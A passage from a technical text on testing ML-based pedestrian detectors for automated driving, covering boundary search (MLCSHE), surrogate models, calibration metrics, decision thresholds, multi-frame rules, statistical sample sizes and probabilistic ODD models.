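In the bus-fare program, the age limit is 18 for rides of any length, so three tests near 18 are good evidence about the whole limit. But the distance at which a detector stops detecting a child can change with the child's coat, the light, the background and many other things at once. If a tester divides each of four properties into ten steps, the boundary crosses roughly 1,000 of the resulting cells. With ten properties, it crosses about a billion.

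Images have many dimensions. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) reviews research in which tiny changes to an input made a classifier give the wrong answer. One explanation it cites is that many small effects add up. Suppose a detector's score depends on a million pixel values, each with a weight of either 0.0001 or −0.0001. Changing every pixel by 0.004, about one brightness level in 256, can lower the score by as much as 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.004 = 0.4.

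That requires every change to push the score in the worst direction. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.0004. Camera noise is therefore unlikely to move the score as far as a deliberate attack can. Fog or a dark coat is more of a concern because it changes many pixels in a related way.

### Searching for the model boundary

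Testers can look for a boundary in the system's behaviour instead of taking it from the specification. Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020) named this approach in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) found boundaries in ordinary programs using little more than differences in the length of text strings, and the researchers had not expected many of them.

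When only one numerical factor varies, the simplest way to search for a boundary is to halve the interval repeatedly. If the detector finds a child at 20 m but not at 40 m, the tester tries 30 m and keeps the half in which the result changes. Five tests narrow the interval from 20 m to about 0.6 m. The method can miss other boundaries if the result changes more than once, as it did for TFv6 among the roadside objects.

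*Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu and Bayley, 2021) presents three strategies for exploring the data to find the borders between classes that a classifier has learned. Images need a different approach, since the point halfway between two photographs is usually a meaningless blend. Mimicry, the tool in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), uses an image generator to gradually add visual features of the classifier's second most likely class to an image, until the top two classes are about equally likely.

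Such images show where a classifier is undecided, but a person may find them ambiguous too, and the car may be safe whichever answer the classifier gives. Sharifi and colleagues raise a related objection to DeepJanus, an earlier tool that finds pairs of similar inputs that a component handles differently. A pair may contain one safe and one unsafe input and still lie in a region where the system is almost always safe.

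### Searching for the hazard boundary with MLCSHE

Sharifi and colleagues designed MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope) to find the hazard boundary directly. It replaces the detector's output with artificial boxes and searches for combinations of traffic scenario and detector output that bring the car close to a hazard. Because MLCSHE does not test a particular detector, its results remain useful after developers retrain the detector.

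In their case study, seven numbers or settings describe the scenario, including the road, the weather and the time of day. Another 22 describe up to two objects that the detector supposedly sees, so the search has 29 dimensions. To make it manageable, MLCSHE uses a *cooperative co-evolutionary algorithm*, which keeps scenarios and detector outputs in two separate populations:

1. It generates ten random scenarios and ten random detector outputs.
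2. It pairs members of one population with selected members of the other and simulates each pair.
3. It scores each pair by its closeness to the hazard boundary, and gives each scenario or output the score of its best pair.
4. It keeps up to three members of each population as partners for the next round: the best one and others chosen at random, provided they differ enough.
5. It recombines and randomly changes good members to make new ones, and repeats from step 2 until it has used up its simulations.

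The score accounts for the possibility that similar situations can end differently. For each pair, the algorithm calculates the share of simulated pairs within a certain distance that were unsafe. The boundary is where this share equals a chosen threshold (10% in the experiments). The score is the larger of the differences between the threshold and the two ends of the share's 95% confidence interval, divided by 0.9 to keep it between 0 (best) and 1 (worst).

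If 2 of 20 neighbours are unsafe, the share is 10%, but the interval runs from 2.8% to 30.1% and the score is 0.22. If 20 of 200 are unsafe, the share is the same, but the interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9% and the score falls to 0.05. The search therefore favours places near the boundary where there is plenty of evidence.

The researchers tested MLCSHE on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The safety requirement was to stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle in front. They compared MLCSHE with random search and with a standard genetic algorithm, which evolves scenarios and detector outputs together in one population. They ran each method ten times, with about 1,300 simulations per run. A simulation took around five minutes, and the whole study took more than 1,800 hours.

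The table shows the average number of different boundary cases that each method found, counting two cases as different if they were more than 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Score below | MLCSHE | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 166.8 | 66.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 315.4 | 94.1 | 19.0 |

MLCSHE found far more cases at the looser limits, while the genetic algorithm did better at the strictest one shown, probably because it concentrates its simulations in a small region. With a stricter definition of "different" (0.3 apart) and a score below 0.10, the number of cases falls to 17.9 for MLCSHE and 8.0 for the genetic algorithm. No method could have achieved a score below 0.01, because that would take more than 4,000 simulations in a single neighbourhood.

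This is good evidence that splitting the search in two helps, though only for one driving system and one requirement in city traffic. Nobody knows how long the boundary is, so 167 cases could cover most of it or very little. Some of the artificial outputs may also be errors that no real detector would make. Sharifi and colleagues point out that such errors do no harm when building a monitor that warns of danger during driving, but they waste simulations for a tester interested in one particular detector.

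The 10% threshold is the biggest obstacle to using the results for a strict constraint. The braking constraint allows only 0.1% of encounters to fail. To show that a neighbourhood meets that limit, a tester would need about 3,000 simulations without a failure. At five minutes per simulation, this would take more than ten days of computing.

### Replacing simulations with predictions

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to run fewer simulations by using a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model that predicts the results of simulations nobody has run yet. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near points already simulated and large elsewhere.

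*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) chooses most of its new tests by finding the point with the lowest value of

|m − 0.5| − κσ

where m is the predicted value between pass (0) and fail (1), σ is the uncertainty and κ sets how much uncertainty counts. With κ = 1, a point with m = 0.5 and σ = 0.05 scores −0.05. A point with m = 0.7 and σ = 0.3 scores −0.10, so the method tests it first, although its prediction is further from the boundary. A fixed share of the tests is random, in case there are failures where the surrogate predicts none.

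A surrogate can also help decide which simulations to skip. *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning* (Aliashrafi Jodat, 2026) describes a method that predicts a safety margin and its likely error. If the prediction is 3 m with an error of 1 m, the test counts as a pass without a simulation. If the prediction is 0.5 m with the same error, the test could pass or fail, so the simulator has to run. A wrong prediction can give a test the wrong result, and the thesis measures how often this happens.

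Concentrating tests near a boundary can make the final map of safe and unsafe states more accurate. In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026), boundary sampling and random sampling needed similar numbers of samples on a 12-dimensional system, but the map from boundary sampling tended to have fewer safe states marked unsafe and fewer unsafe states marked safe.

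The choice of measurement matters as much as the choice of test points. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) notes that Gaussian processes, as normally used, assume a quantity that changes continuously. The smallest distance to the pedestrian is therefore a better input than "hit" or "missed". But a single measurement can hide a second kind of failure. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes two groups of critical cases, one in which the car left the road and a smaller one in which the solver failed. To find the smaller group, a surrogate that used only the car's sideways movement needed many more simulations than one that alternated between sideways movement and solver failure.

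These methods work best with few factors. *AutoODD* (2025) warns that when there are many dimensions, a Gaussian process often rates several directions as equally promising, and the search can get stuck in one area. For the braking constraint, a tester could search over height, distance, speed and illumination, and use a pairwise array to vary clothing, weather and background.

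## Testing probability thresholds

The illustrative braking constraint contains two numbers that look like probabilities. The detector's box must have a confidence score of at least 0.5, and the detector must succeed in at least 99.9% of encounters. Boundary-value analysis works for the score, at least in the software that reads it, but not for the success rate, because a single encounter only passes or fails. To check the rate, the tester has to run many encounters and calculate what success rate the results support.

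### Testing around a score of 0.5

The decision logic compares the score with 0.5, so it can contain the same mistakes as the bus-fare program. A tester can bypass the detector and inject boxes with scores of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. The car should ignore the first box and brake for the other two. If a programmer wrote "more than 0.5" instead of "at least 0.5", only the test at 0.50 fails. A fourth test at 0.4996 would catch a module that rounds scores to two decimal places, since rounding would raise the score to 0.50 and make the car brake.

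The tester cannot set the detector's score directly, because it is an output, and so cannot choose in advance an image that scores exactly 0.50. The tester can gradually add fog to a rendered scene until the score crosses 0.5, but the resulting image is close to the threshold only for that version of the model. After retraining, the same image may score 0.3 or 0.8.

It is more useful to record the scores of all test images and count how many lie near the threshold. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images of children at dusk score between 0.50 and 0.55. The detector passes on all 200, but a slightly dirty lens could cause it to miss many of those children.

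### What a score means

Training doesn't guarantee that a detector is calibrated, so boxes with a score of 0.8 may be right much more or less than 80% of the time. Many networks produce their scores with softmax, a function whose outputs are positive and add up to 1. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) warns that such numbers satisfy the rules of probability but don't necessarily match any observed frequency.

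To measure calibration, testers sort the boxes into groups by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its boxes that match a real object. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) uses the resulting measure, the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). In its usual form, it is

D-ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

where N is the total number of boxes, n_b the number in group b, a_b the share that are right and c_b their average score. Here is an invented example with 1,000 boxes.

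| Scores | Boxes | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 600 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 150 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Above 0.8 | 250 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

The D-ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.0545. The gap between confidence and precision is largest just above the threshold, where only half of the boxes the car brakes for are correct.

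A low D-ECE can be misleading because detectors produce many boxes with scores close to zero, a drawback that *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists. Adding 9,000 boxes with a score of 0.01, of which 1% are right, would cut the error in the example to about 0.005 without changing any box that the car acts on. D-ECE doesn't help in choosing a threshold either. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on four detectors and found that minimising D-ECE leads to a threshold near 1.0, which discards almost every box.

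For a safety constraint, the main limitation is that a missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no score, so a detector that never draws a box around a child at dusk can still be perfectly calibrated. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) describes the related problem that detectors give no probability that an area is empty. When the researchers used the scores of two detectors as a substitute, the calibration error for regions of one size was 0.99. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts a model's outputs into probabilities, reduced the error to 0.002, but on regions of other sizes the error returned to roughly its original level.

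Recalibration can also change what the car does, so testers need to rerun the earlier tests afterward, as they do after retraining. Suppose recalibration lowers the score for a child from 0.62 to 0.48. If the threshold stays at 0.5, the car no longer brakes for that child. If the team lowers the threshold to match, the car behaves as before, because methods such as Platt scaling normally keep the scores in the same order. Recalibration can make scores easier to interpret, but it cannot recover a pedestrian the detector drew no box around.

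Calibration often fails when conditions differ from those in the training data. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that scores may become too high or too low, and the error can vary with the type and size of object. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes work by Kuzucu and colleagues in which recalibration improved the scores on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Good calibration on clear days is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in fog, and the tester has to measure calibration separately in each condition that matters.

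### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold removes false alarms but adds misses. With calibrated scores, a team can derive the threshold from the harm that each error causes. Suppose a miss does 9 units of harm and braking for nothing does 1. If a box is right with probability p, ignoring it does 9p units of harm on average and braking does 1 − p. These are equal at p = 0.1, so the car should brake for every box with a score above 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 would be correct only if both errors were equally harmful.

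In practice, testers count both kinds of error at several thresholds. The figures below are invented.

| Threshold | Children missed, out of 1,000 at dusk | False alarms in 10,000 empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 4 |

If the constraints allow 10 misses and 30 false alarms, none of these thresholds meets both, though a value between 0.3 and 0.5 might. If no threshold does, the team has to improve the detector or add another sensor.

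The team should choose the threshold on one set of images and test it on another. If it tries 100 thresholds on the test set and keeps the best, part of the result is luck. The final test also has to use the threshold that the car will use. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a study in which Oksuz and colleagues tuned thresholds on data like the training data and then tested the detector on a different driving dataset, where most of its errors were missed objects. Tuning a threshold this way does not guarantee any particular miss rate once conditions change.

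### Rules over several frames

Many systems act only after several frames agree. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a study of how hardware faults affect detectors, counts an error as persistent if it appears in at least 10 of 15 consecutive frames. The study estimates that a persistent false object becomes critical after about 0.5 s, or 15 frames at 30 frames per second.

A car that used the same rule to accept pedestrians would have a new boundary to test. The tester can inject sequences with 9, 10 and 11 detections in 15 frames, and one with 10 detections spread over 16 frames, which should not count. The rule also delays acceptance, because the tenth detection comes at least 0.3 s after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 m in that time.

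Trackers also commonly use such rules to keep a known object in memory when the detector briefly loses it. In the system described in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops an object after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash with a stopped car ahead. The important tests therefore use 8 and 9 misses for the tracker, and 13 and 14 for the whole car.

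The car's safety under these rules depends on how misses cluster. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 7% of frames, the limit in SMIRK's specification. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the probability of five in a row is 0.07⁵, or about 0.0000017. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector misses the same pedestrians in every frame, the probability is 7%, about 42,000 times as high.

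Most real detectors probably fall in between. A simple model adds one number, r, the probability that a miss is followed by another miss. The probability of five misses in a row is then 0.07 × r⁴, and the probability of 14 is 0.07 × r¹³.

| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | Five misses in a row | 14 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (independent) | 1.1 frames | 0.00017% | practically zero |
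| 50% | 2 frames | 0.44% | 0.00085% |
| 90% | 10 frames | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| 100% (fully correlated) | whole encounter | 7% | 7% |

All four detectors have the same miss rate per frame, so that rate alone can't show whether a multi-frame rule works.

*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes the correlation to lasting features of the object and its surroundings, such as a dark coat. The researchers added a property to each tracked object for whether the detector can currently detect it, and this property tends to persist between frames. Misses are independent in the special case where the property doesn't depend on its value in the previous frame.

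Even this kind of model can underestimate the probability of long runs of misses if some people are much harder to detect than others. Suppose the detector never finds 5% of pedestrians and misses the rest in a random 2.1% of frames. The overall miss rate is still 7%, and a miss follows a miss 72% of the time. The model gives a probability of about 0.1% for 14 misses in a row, but the true probability is 5%. Testers should therefore record the longest run of misses in each encounter instead of calculating it from frame statistics.

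Studies of whole driving systems also show that the length of gaps in detection matters. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) varied the perception errors of a car following another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect.

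*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) gives a more recent example. When the perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 s on a highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new and started braking 0.6 s late on average. The study examined deliberate attacks on a laser sensor, so it shows how harmful such gaps can be but not how often they occur naturally.

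Waiting for several frames filters out random flickers but not persistent false alarms. For example, a life-size picture of a person on a bus shelter may look like a pedestrian in every frame. Tests for ghost braking should include objects like this that stay in view for several seconds.

### How many passes support a success rate

The required success rate needs a different kind of calculation. If a detector fails in a share p of encounters, the probability that n independent encounters all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses n so that a detector at the limit of what is acceptable would have only a small probability α of passing them all:

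n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For a required success rate of 99%, p is 0.01. With α = 0.05, the formula gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299 passes and no failures. Testers describe this result as support for a 99% success rate at 95% confidence.

| Required success rate | Passes needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Each additional nine multiplies the number of tests by about ten. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the permitted failure rate.

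The 95% confidence level means that a detector that fails in 1% of encounters or more would pass all 299 tests at most 5% of the time. A detector that has passed is not necessarily 95% likely to fail in fewer than 1% of encounters, because that probability also depends on how reliable such detectors usually are.

The formula assumes independent tests, but images from one encounter are not independent. If each encounter supplies m images whose results have a correlation of ρ, then n images provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At 10 images per encounter, 2,990 images count as about 544 if the correlation is 0.5, and as 299, one for each encounter, if it is 1. Delseny and colleagues also warn that independence may not hold in practice.

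Delseny and colleagues also convert a failure rate per object into failures per hour, which helps in choosing the requirement. They assume that a car must recognise one obstacle per minute in a city and one per hour in the countryside. A 99.9% success rate then means one failure every 17 hours in the city and one every 1,000 hours in the countryside. For city driving, 99.9% looks lenient unless other safeguards catch most of the misses.

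### Allowing some failures

Requiring no failures makes the calculation simple but rejects many good detectors. A detector that fails in 0.5% of encounters has half the failure rate that a 99% requirement allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests in a row. The tester can allow some failures by running more tests. Each row below gives 95% confidence in a success rate of 99%.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a detector with a 0.5% failure rate passes |
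|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose a team plans 299 tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 473 tests with one failure allowed. A detector with a failure rate of exactly 1% now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

The closer the detector is to the limit, the more tests it takes to tell them apart. Wiesbrock gives a formula for this. Let p be the highest permitted failure rate, q the detector's expected failure rate, α the risk of accepting a detector at the limit and β the risk of rejecting one that is as good as expected. (Wiesbrock uses the letters α and β the other way round.) Then

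n ≥ (z_α √(p(1 − p)) + z_β √(q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)²

where z_α and z_β come from the normal distribution and equal 1.645 for a risk of 5%. With a limit of 1% and both risks at 5%, the formula gives:

| Expected failure rate | Tests needed (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 575 |
| 0.5% | 3,130 |
| 0.8% | 24,100 |
| 0.9% | 101,800 |

With 3,130 tests, the tester accepts the detector if no more than 22 fail. The formula is an approximation and is less accurate when few failures are expected. For an expected failure rate of 0.1%, an exact calculation gives 628 tests with two failures allowed, instead of the formula's 575. When a detector barely meets its requirement, improving it may take less effort than proving that it meets the requirement.

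Wiesbrock also gives a formula for the number of tests, n, needed to estimate the failure rate to within a margin d. At 95% confidence, it is n ≥ (1.96/d)² × p̂, where p̂ is the observed failure rate. An observed rate of 0.5% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points require 4,802 tests. If no test fails, p̂ is zero and the formula wrongly gives a minimum of zero tests, so the zero-failure formula should replace it.

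On public roads, a failed test can injure someone, so the decision to continue after a failure depends on that risk as well as the statistics. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) represents the tester's belief about the failure rate as a Gamma distribution with parameters a and b. Each failure adds 1 to a, and each test adds 1 to b. If both start at 1, then one failure in 299 tests brings a to 2 and b to 300, which gives an 80% probability that the failure rate is below 1%. Another 175 passes would raise that probability to 95%.

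The estimated failure rate at that point is a/b, or 1 in 150, so those 175 tests would cause about 1.2 more failures on average. In the simplest version of the model, a manufacturer should stop if it values proving safety only as much as avoiding one failure, but has reason to continue if it values proving safety ten times as much. The starting belief needs scrutiny because beginning with b = 100 has almost the same effect as counting 100 passes that nobody observed.

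These calculations don't apply to tests that a search algorithm picked because they were likely to fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding a failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. A system that fails half the tests in a search near a failure boundary doesn't necessarily fail half the time in use.

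When failures are too rare to estimate with ordinary random tests, testers can use *importance sampling*, which means including more of the difficult situations and giving each one less weight. Suppose children at dusk make up 1 in 1,000 encounters but half of a set of 1,000 tests. Each of those 500 tests gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 100 of them fail, they add 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002 to the overall failure rate, which equals their 20% failure rate multiplied by the 1 in 1,000 chance of such an encounter.

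### Proving a rate for every combination

A success rate can apply to the whole ODD, to each pair of values or to each cell, and the number of tests needed depends heavily on which is chosen. Proving a 99% success rate in each of the 9,216 valid cells of the ten-factor junction model takes 9,216 × 299 = 2,755,584 tests, all of which must pass. At five minutes per simulation, as in the MLCSHE study, one computer would take 26 years to run them.

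Proving 99% for every pair of values takes far fewer tests, because each test counts towards 45 pairs. Time of day and street condition have the most combinations of any two factors, with 20. Each test contains only one of these, so the minimum is 20 × 299 = 5,980 tests. Repeating the 21-test pairwise array 299 times would take 6,279 tests, close to that minimum. Any three factors have at most 60 combinations, so the minimum for three-way combinations is 17,940 tests.

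Almost any real detector would be rejected if it had to pass all 5,980 tests. Even one that fails in only 0.1% of encounters, a tenth of the allowed rate, would pass them all only about 0.25% of the time. If the tester instead runs 1,049 tests for each of the 20 combinations and allows up to five failures in each, the same detector would pass in all 20 combinations about 98% of the time, but the total rises to 20,980 tests.

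### Correcting for many claims

The model has 321 valid pairs of values. If the detector's failure rate were exactly 1% in all of them, each pair would have about a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests, so about 16 pairs would pass by luck on average. The *Bonferroni correction* deals with this by dividing α by the number of claims. With α = 0.05/321, the zero-failure formula requires 873 passes per pair instead of 299, and the minimum number of tests for all pairs rises from 5,980 to 17,460. The correction works even though the same test counts towards many pairs.

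The team doesn't need the correction if it accepts the detector only when all 321 pairs pass. In that case, 299 tests per pair are enough, because a detector with an unacceptable pair would be accepted only if it passed in that pair, which happens at most 5% of the time. But if three pairs fail and the team removes them from the ODD and declares the other 318 safe, it needs the correction, because it is making a separate claim about each remaining pair and some of them may have passed by luck.

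For the braking constraint, one set of tests could meet these requirements together. The constraint has eight groups in the ten-factor model (children and adults at four times of day), and supporting 99.9% for each group takes 8 × 2,995 = 23,960 passes. If the tester spreads each group's tests evenly over the other factors, every pair of values appears in at least 1,198 tests, which is enough to support 99% for every pair even with the Bonferroni correction. These figures again assume that no test fails. Allowing five failures per group would require about 10,500 tests in each, or 84,000 in total.

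### What a rate for a pair hides

A success rate for a pair of values averages over the other eight factors, and it holds only for the mix of conditions tested. For example, the pair "night, icy street" contains 288 valid cells. If all the cells are equally common, the detector could fail every time in two of them and still succeed in 99.3% of tests for the pair. One of those two cells might contain a child walking against a low-contrast background, the kind of case the constraint is meant to cover.

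Whether testing finds such a cell depends on how the tester chooses the tests. If the tester draws 299 tests for this pair at random from the 288 cells, there is a 35% chance that none of them falls in a particular cell. Repeating the same pairwise array is much worse, because an array of 21 tests can include "night, icy street" at most twice. All 299 or so tests for that pair would come from the same one or two cells, however many images the team produced.

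Spreading the 1,198 tests evenly gives about four tests per cell. That is enough to reveal a cell in which the detector always fails, but a detector with a 20% failure rate in a cell would still pass all four tests there 41% of the time. If the team suspects a particular cell, it has to test that cell separately, and showing a 99% success rate there takes another 299 passes.

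## Why a probabilistic input space is harder to cover

One correct fare in each cell is good evidence that the bus-fare function works. For a detector, 100% coverage is much weaker evidence, because results vary within each cell. Testers also rarely know how often each cell occurs in real operation, so they can't easily use the results to estimate how often the detector will fail on the road.

### Variation inside a cell

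Suppose a detector misses the child in 5% of the images in one cell. A single test has a 5% chance of revealing this, and 59 independent tests raise the chance to 95%. But the cell counts as covered after the first test. If 100 cells each have a failure rate of 5%, a test set with one image per cell will expose only about five of them.

Stefani and colleagues accept this limit on their coverage measure and explain it with Voas's model of conventional software testing. In that model, a test reveals a fault only if it executes the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corrupted state affects an output. Covering a cell achieves only the first of these steps.

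Properties that the model leaves out add to the variation. Twenty two-valued properties, such as whether the person wears a hat or carries an umbrella, would give each cell 1,048,576 variants. The 9,216 valid cells of the ten-factor junction model would then have about 9.7 billion variants in total.

These properties also affect the cell's failure rate. Suppose the detector misses half of the people in dark coats and nobody else. If one person in ten wears a dark coat, the failure rate is 5%. In winter, when four in ten wear one, it rises to 20%, although neither the detector nor the model has changed. A tester who renders 59 images of one figure in a light coat will find no failures in either season.

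### Unknown and changing probabilities

To estimate how often the detector fails on the road, the tester needs to know how likely each cell is to occur. The ten factors of the junction model have 27 values between them. If the factors were independent, 17 numbers would describe all their probabilities, because the last probability for each factor follows from the others. Without independence, the tester needs 9,215 numbers, one for every valid cell except the last.

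Assuming independence can cause large errors. Wiesbrock gives the example of a risk analysis that covers storms and lightning, which often occur together. Suppose storms occur in 2% of operating hours and lightning in 1%. If the two were independent, both would occur in 0.02% of hours. If half of all lightning comes with a storm, the true figure is 0.5%, which is 25 times as high.

Statisticians commonly describe such dependencies with a Bayesian network or a copula. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows lead from each factor to the factors that depend on it, and each dependent factor has a table of conditional probabilities. If temperature has five classes and depends on four seasons and four times of day, its table has 80 entries. Splitting every temperature class in two doubles the table to 160 entries. A *copula* combines the separate distributions of numerical factors into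 a joint distribution, using parameters for how strongly the factors vary together. A *vine copula* does this pair by pair, and ten factors make 45 pairs.

Neither tool removes any cells. Stefani and colleagues point out that both only estimate which cells are likely, and that their parameters may be hard to measure.

Random sampling doesn't require a model of these dependencies, because real traffic already contains them, but it seldom produces the rare combinations. If children crossing at dusk make up 1 in 1,000 encounters, a tester who needs 299 of them has to record 299,000 encounters on average. Large collections of simulated data can be just as uneven. In the DLR team's aircraft data, the covered cells contain about 305 rows on average, while almost 97% of the cells are empty.

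The probabilities can also change after release. The detector in the earlier example finds half of the children at dusk and 99.9% of all other pedestrians, so it fails in 0.15% of encounters overall. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a region where children at dusk make up 1 in 100 encounters, the overall failure rate becomes

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%, four times as high with the same software. This kind of shift leaves the failure rate in each cell unchanged, so the tester can recalculate the total from the old results. A shift inside the cells, such as a new fashion for dark coats, requires new tests.

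### Two testers, two accuracies

The share of tests that passed can be misleading if it ignores how likely each input is to occur, but these probabilities are hard to obtain. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that distinguishes dogs from cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its developer has promised a customer that it will classify 90% of images in Germany correctly. The customer hires two testers, who each choose 1,000 images.

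| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| In proportion to Germany's dogs and cats | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, which gives 90.7%. The first tester would accept the system and the second would reject it, although both ran the tests correctly.

Cats make up 90% of the first test set but only 57.1% of the population, an excess of 32.9 percentage points. Multiplying this excess by the 10-point difference in accuracy between the two animals gives an error of 3.3 points, the gap between 94% and 90.7%. The error disappears if the proportions are right or if the system is equally good at both animals. Measured accuracy therefore depends most on the choice of tests when a detector's performance varies widely between groups.

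A combinatorial test set tends to spread its tests evenly. With 500 dogs and 500 cats, the expected accuracy is 90.0%, which is close to the truth only because the two animals are almost equally common. Children at dusk are much rarer than other pedestrians. An even spread over two types of person and four times of day would make them one eighth of the tests, and the detector in the earlier example would score 93.7%. Its true success rate is 99.85%, so the measured failure rate would be about 40 times the true one. If a detector instead did worst in a very common situation, an even spread would make it look better than it is.

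In 2024, Wiesbrock and Großmann wrote that a test set must be complete, representative and large enough before a model's accuracy on it can serve as an estimate for the operational design domain (ODD). Combinatorial testing aims only at completeness. In his 2026 report, Wiesbrock again argues that combinatorial test results are not valid without statistical information about where the system will operate.

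The argument is correct for overall accuracy, but the "true" figure of 90.7% assumes that the images the system receives have the same three-to-four ratio as the animals themselves. A camera on a street might record four dogs for every cat, because people walk their dogs. The accuracy would then be 87%, and the developer would have broken the promise.

### Experiments with n-wise test sets

Wiesbrock and Großmann tried this on CenterNet, an object detector, with photographs from COCO, a large public dataset. They described each photograph by four classes of content (person, vehicle, outdoor and accessory) and by properties such as a person's age. They then selected test sets of the same size, some with two-way, three-way or four-way coverage and others at random, and repeated the selection several times.

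Accuracy on the combinatorial sets differed from accuracy on the random sets. As coverage rose from two-way to four-way, the combinatorial sets became less like the original data. This would be expected, because a stricter coverage requirement leaves less room for common combinations in a set of fixed size. The accuracies appear only in a plot, without stated values.

One detector and one dataset cannot support the paper's conclusion that n-wise testing will never reproduce the developer's quality figures for a learned system. The test images also came from the training data, and the distribution of those data served as the standard, so a random selection was bound to come close to the developer's figure. The experiment shows that the choice of tests changes the measured accuracy, but it does not show which choice best predicts accuracy on a street.

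A second experiment used PETA, a dataset of pedestrians labelled with attributes such as age and clothing. The developer's accuracy for the classifier was about 95.5%. The team selected test sets in five ways:

- evenly over the attributes, as in combinatorial testing;
- at random from PETA;
- with each attribute as common as in PETA, but ignoring dependencies between attributes;
- with each attribute as common as public statistics and the researchers' own experience suggested, again ignoring dependencies;
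- with the same estimates plus estimated dependencies.

The even selection gave an accuracy clearly different from the developer's. Matching each attribute's frequency brought the result much closer, and it made little difference whether the frequencies came from PETA or from estimates. Adding the estimated dependencies brought it closer still. Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024), in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems*, also compared such methods and concluded that the test set's make-up strongly affects the measured quality.

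These results suggest that rough estimates can be good enough, which matters because exact ones are rarely available. But agreement with 95.5% is a strange standard of success, because an independent test is supposed to reveal whether the developer's data are biased. If PETA had contained far too few elderly people, a good estimate of the real population should have produced a different accuracy. Neither experiment compared its estimates with failures in actual use, and in 2026 Wiesbrock still cited earlier experiments as evidence that even rough statistical models do much better than combinatorial selection.

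### Building a probabilistically extended ontology

Wiesbrock proposes to solve the problem with a *probabilistically extended ontology* (PEON), an ontology of the ODD with an occurrence probability for every cell. Nobody could enter all those probabilities by hand, so the modeller provides two simpler kinds of information and a program calculates the rest.

The first kind is the *marginal distribution* of each factor, which gives the probability of each value regardless of other factors. For example, each season has a probability of 0.25, and weather services publish how often it rains. For wind speed, the modeller can enter the parameters of a Weibull distribution, a standard curve that fits wind speeds well. The program then calculates how often the wind is "strong", and recalculates if the definition of "strong" changes.

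The second kind describes how factors depend on each other. Some dependencies are strict rules, such as no snow in warm weather. Suppose it snows on 5% of days and 20% of days are cold.

| Weather | If independent | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, cold | 1% | 5% |
| Snow, warm | 4% | 0% |
| No snow, cold | 19% | 15% |
| No snow, warm | 76% | 80% |

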